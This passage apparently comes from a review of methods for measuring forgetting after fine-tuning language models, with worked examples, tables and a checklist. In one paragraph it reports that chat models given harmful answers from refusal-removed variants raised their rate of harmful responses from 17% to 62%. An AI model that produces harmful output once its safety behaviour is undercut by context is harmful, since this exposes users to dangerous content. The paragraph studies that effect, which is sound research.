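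The collapse happens because the model first learns to raise the scores of all the answers on B's list, whatever the question. Suppose the model gives Boston, the right answer for someone in group A, a score of 5, and gives Oslo, from B's list, a score of 2. Adding 4 to Oslo's score on every question puts it ahead of Boston, 6 to 5, but the model still has the information that favoured Boston. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They regard this decline, which came from changes specific to each fact, as the real forgetting.

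They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. When the new facts were arbitrary, recall of the old facts recovered during training. When the new facts were about real products, whose names give clues to the kind of manufacturer, it never did. But the researchers restored most of the old facts by removing the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. So a model can fail to recall old facts throughout training even though it still stores most of them.

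Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such hidden knowledge lasts. They pretrained models on sequences from an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the deleted rules. But when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still use it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. The two times depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$:

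$$t_{\text{suppressed}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{lost}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time until the behaviour disappears, but quadruples the time until the underlying ability does. A low rate therefore protects the ability more than the behaviour, while a very long run can damage both. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. If the separation also occurs in larger models, the early dip that Ren and colleagues found may have been mostly suppression of the behaviour, and the late decline that Qi and colleagues found may have been a real loss of ability. Recovery tests at both points could check this.

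### Giving the tuned model's answer to its parent

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recover lost abilities without changing any weights. The fine-tuned model first answers the question. Its parent, the model before this fine-tuning, then receives the question, that answer and an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error. The parent writes the final response. The researchers tested 19 pairs of models on mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal. These are some of the averages:

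| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned model | Parent with the tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Following instructions, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Noticing that a query isn't about food, nutrition models | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

They summarise each result as the share of the gap between the two models that the method closes:

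$$R = \frac{s_{\text{combined}} - \min(s_{\text{parent}}, s_{\text{tuned}})}{|s_{\text{parent}} - s_{\text{tuned}}|}$$

For AIME, this is 42.5 points out of 44.7, or 95%.

The method is useful to developers, but it doesn't show that the tuned model kept its old abilities, because the parent model supplies them. When the tuned nutrition models received their own answers as context instead of the parent's, they replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time.

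The study also shows that a score can fall sharply without any change to the weights. Tang and colleagues gave ordinary chat models harmful answers written by versions of the same models altered to stop refusing. The ordinary models' average rate of harmful responses rose from 17% to 62%. Their safety training was still in the weights, but it had much less effect in that context.

### What recovery does and doesn't prove

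Different kinds of recovery support different conclusions:

| What restored the score | What this suggests | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | The tuned model still has the ability | The prompt taught the task or hinted at the answers |
| Retraining on other arbitrary facts | The tested facts were still stored | The test answers leaked into the retraining data |
| Retraining on examples of a skill | The skill was partly intact | The model learned the skill again |
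| Passing the answer to the parent | The tuned model's answer was useful | The parent supplied the missing ability |

Skills are harder to test than facts because a few examples of arithmetic can teach a rule that applies to every test question. Researchers therefore need a control, such as a similar model that never had the skill. If the tuned model needs 100 examples to reach 70% accuracy and the control needs 5,000, the tuned model had probably kept much of the skill. If both need 5,000, there is little sign that the tuned model had kept any of it. Jin and colleagues had no such control when they found recovery through reinforcement learning in the card game, so some of that recovery may be relearning.

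Failing to recover an ability is also inconclusive, because a better prompt might have worked. One successful test can show that the ability is still there, but even many failed tests only strengthen the evidence that it is lost.

A suppressed ability may be as useless to a user as a lost one. The difference matters more to a developer, who might restore a suppressed ability with little effort.

### Right answers that the scoring program rejects

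A model can also give the right answer and get no credit for it. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and others gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. The amount of forgetting the researchers measured therefore depended heavily on how they extracted the answers.

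The prompt format can also affect the score. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, in a layout called a chat template. Without these markers, a chat model may continue the question instead of answering it. A base model can have trouble when the markers are included, because it may not have been trained on them. When Harmon and colleagues tested code-trained base models, the models seemed to have forgotten a lot with a chat-style prompt, but much less with a few solved examples in the prompt.

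To separate these failures, researchers can split accuracy into three factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{readable} \mid \text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$$

Here "readable" means that the scoring program can find an answer. Some invented numbers show how much this can change the conclusion:

| Model | Finished | Readable, if finished | Correct, if readable | Accuracy |
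|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 80% | 75% | 72% | 43.2% |

Accuracy falls by 23 points, but the readable answers are slightly more accurate than before. The 72% may overstate the tuned model's ability if the model finishes mainly the easier questions, as may have happened in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments. Comparing only the questions both models answered readably reduces this bias. Researchers can also raise the length limit, check rejected answers by hand, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options.

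*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separately scores what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. It also has a separate measure for the share of answers that a program can read. Measuring format errors separately is better than ignoring them, because a model that can no longer produce a required format has become worse for many users.

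Researchers sometimes use a benchmark to score something other than the ability it was designed to test. Tang and colleagues used MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, to check only whether the model wrote the word for "answer" in the right language. They report a fall from 90.6% to 50.2%, which does not show whether the model became worse at mathematics.

Jin and colleagues tracked format errors separately in the card game and found that the model had learned the format well before its OOD accuracy began to fall. They could therefore rule out format as the cause of the decline.

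### One test set may not speak for others

Even a properly scored test covers only part of an ability. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data and found that its scores on broad tests of knowledge and instruction following barely changed (+0.4% and +0.7%), but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

Boglioni and colleagues asked whether a model that does better on one shifted test also does better on others. They used the seven shifted language-inference datasets to test many checkpoints from their OPT and OLMo 2 runs. They then calculated partial correlations between OOD test scores, which remove the effect of in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A simple correlation would be misleading because scores on both tests tend to rise as the model learns the task.

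Take four checkpoints of an invented model with two OOD tests, A and B:

| ID accuracy | Test A | Predicted A | Difference | Test B | Predicted B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 50% | +2 | 49% | 50% | −1 |
| 70% | 53% | 55% | −2 | 55% | 56% | −1 |
| 80% | 58% | 60% | −2 | 67% | 62% | +5 |
| 90% | 67% | 65% | +2 | 65% | 68% | −3 |

The predictions come from the best straight line between ID accuracy and each test. The scores on A and B have a correlation of +0.77, so the tests seem to agree. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two columns of differences:

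$$\rho = \frac{(2)(-1) + (-2)(-1) + (-2)(5) + (2)(-3)}{\sqrt{16}\,\sqrt{36}} = \frac{-16}{24} \approx -0.67$$

When this model does better on test A than its ID accuracy predicts, it tends to do worse than predicted on test B. A researcher who chose a checkpoint using only A could pick one that is unusually bad on B.

In the experiments, the sign of the partial correlation between two tests depended on the model, and larger models didn't show a clearer pattern. A fall in accuracy on one OOD test is therefore poor evidence of a fall on others, even within the same task.

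Noise probably explains some of the variation. All four OPT models trained on MNLI scored between 49.9% and 50.9% on the dataset WNLI, where guessing gives 50%. Small differences between such scores are mostly due to chance, so correlations between them could easily be positive or negative. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reached only 61.2% on MNLI, so it had barely learned the task. The study also covers only one task and at most 128 training examples, so the test results might agree more in models trained on larger datasets.

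### Test questions seen in pretraining

A base model may do well on a public test because its pretraining data contained the questions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions were in the data, and the base model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, so it scores 67% overall. If fine-tuning makes it forget only the memorised answers, its overall score falls 7 points to 60%, but it is no worse at answering new questions.

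This kind of contamination is hard to rule out. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting it and got inconclusive results in most cases, although they saw no sign that the models had memorised whole test sets. OLMo 2's pretraining data is public, but its size made it impractical for them to search it for test questions.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using invented facts, as Zheng and colleagues did, or unusual rules, as in the card game. For ordinary abilities, they can write new questions after pretraining ends, or reword old ones. If the tuned model loses accuracy only on the original wording, it has probably lost memorised answers or become more sensitive to wording.

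### Changes that an average hides

An unchanged score doesn't show that a model has kept everything it knew. Harmon and colleagues compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. If $F$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and $G$ the share that go from wrong to right, then

$$A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}} = F - G$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but 120 answers change from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. The average is unchanged, although the model now fails 120 questions it used to get right. Harmon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Qwen model further pretrained on code. They measured little forgetting from its average scores but a moderate amount from its individual answers.

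Some of these changes are just lucky guesses that later went wrong. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - A_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - A_{\text{after}})$$

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is $0.1 \times 0.3$, or 3%. Chance could therefore explain about 30 of the 120 losses, leaving about 90.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Models often have partial knowledge, and Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, it will go from right to wrong in 21% of pairs of attempts ($0.7 \times 0.3$), even with no training between them. Testing the base model twice would show how many answers change from random sampling alone.

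### Checks before reporting a lost ability

A study that reports a lost ability should do the following:

1. Test the base model more than once and repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds. The loss should be clearly larger than the differences between repeated runs.
2. Give each model a prompt format that suits it and enough room to finish. Report unfinished, unreadable and wrong answers separately.
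3. Use several tests of the same ability, including questions that can't have been in the pretraining data.
4. Publish the answers to individual questions, so that others can see which ones the model no longer gets right.
5. Try several other prompts on the tuned model, including some with solved examples, and give the same prompts to the base model.
6. Retrain a copy briefly on examples that don't reveal the test answers. For a skill, do the same with a model that never had it.

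If the score fails the second check, there is a problem with the output, but the study hasn't yet shown a problem with the ability. If the loss passes the first four checks but a new prompt or brief retraining reverses it, the ability was probably suppressed. Researchers should call the ability lost only if the loss also passes the last two checks, and they should list the prompts and retraining that failed to restore it.
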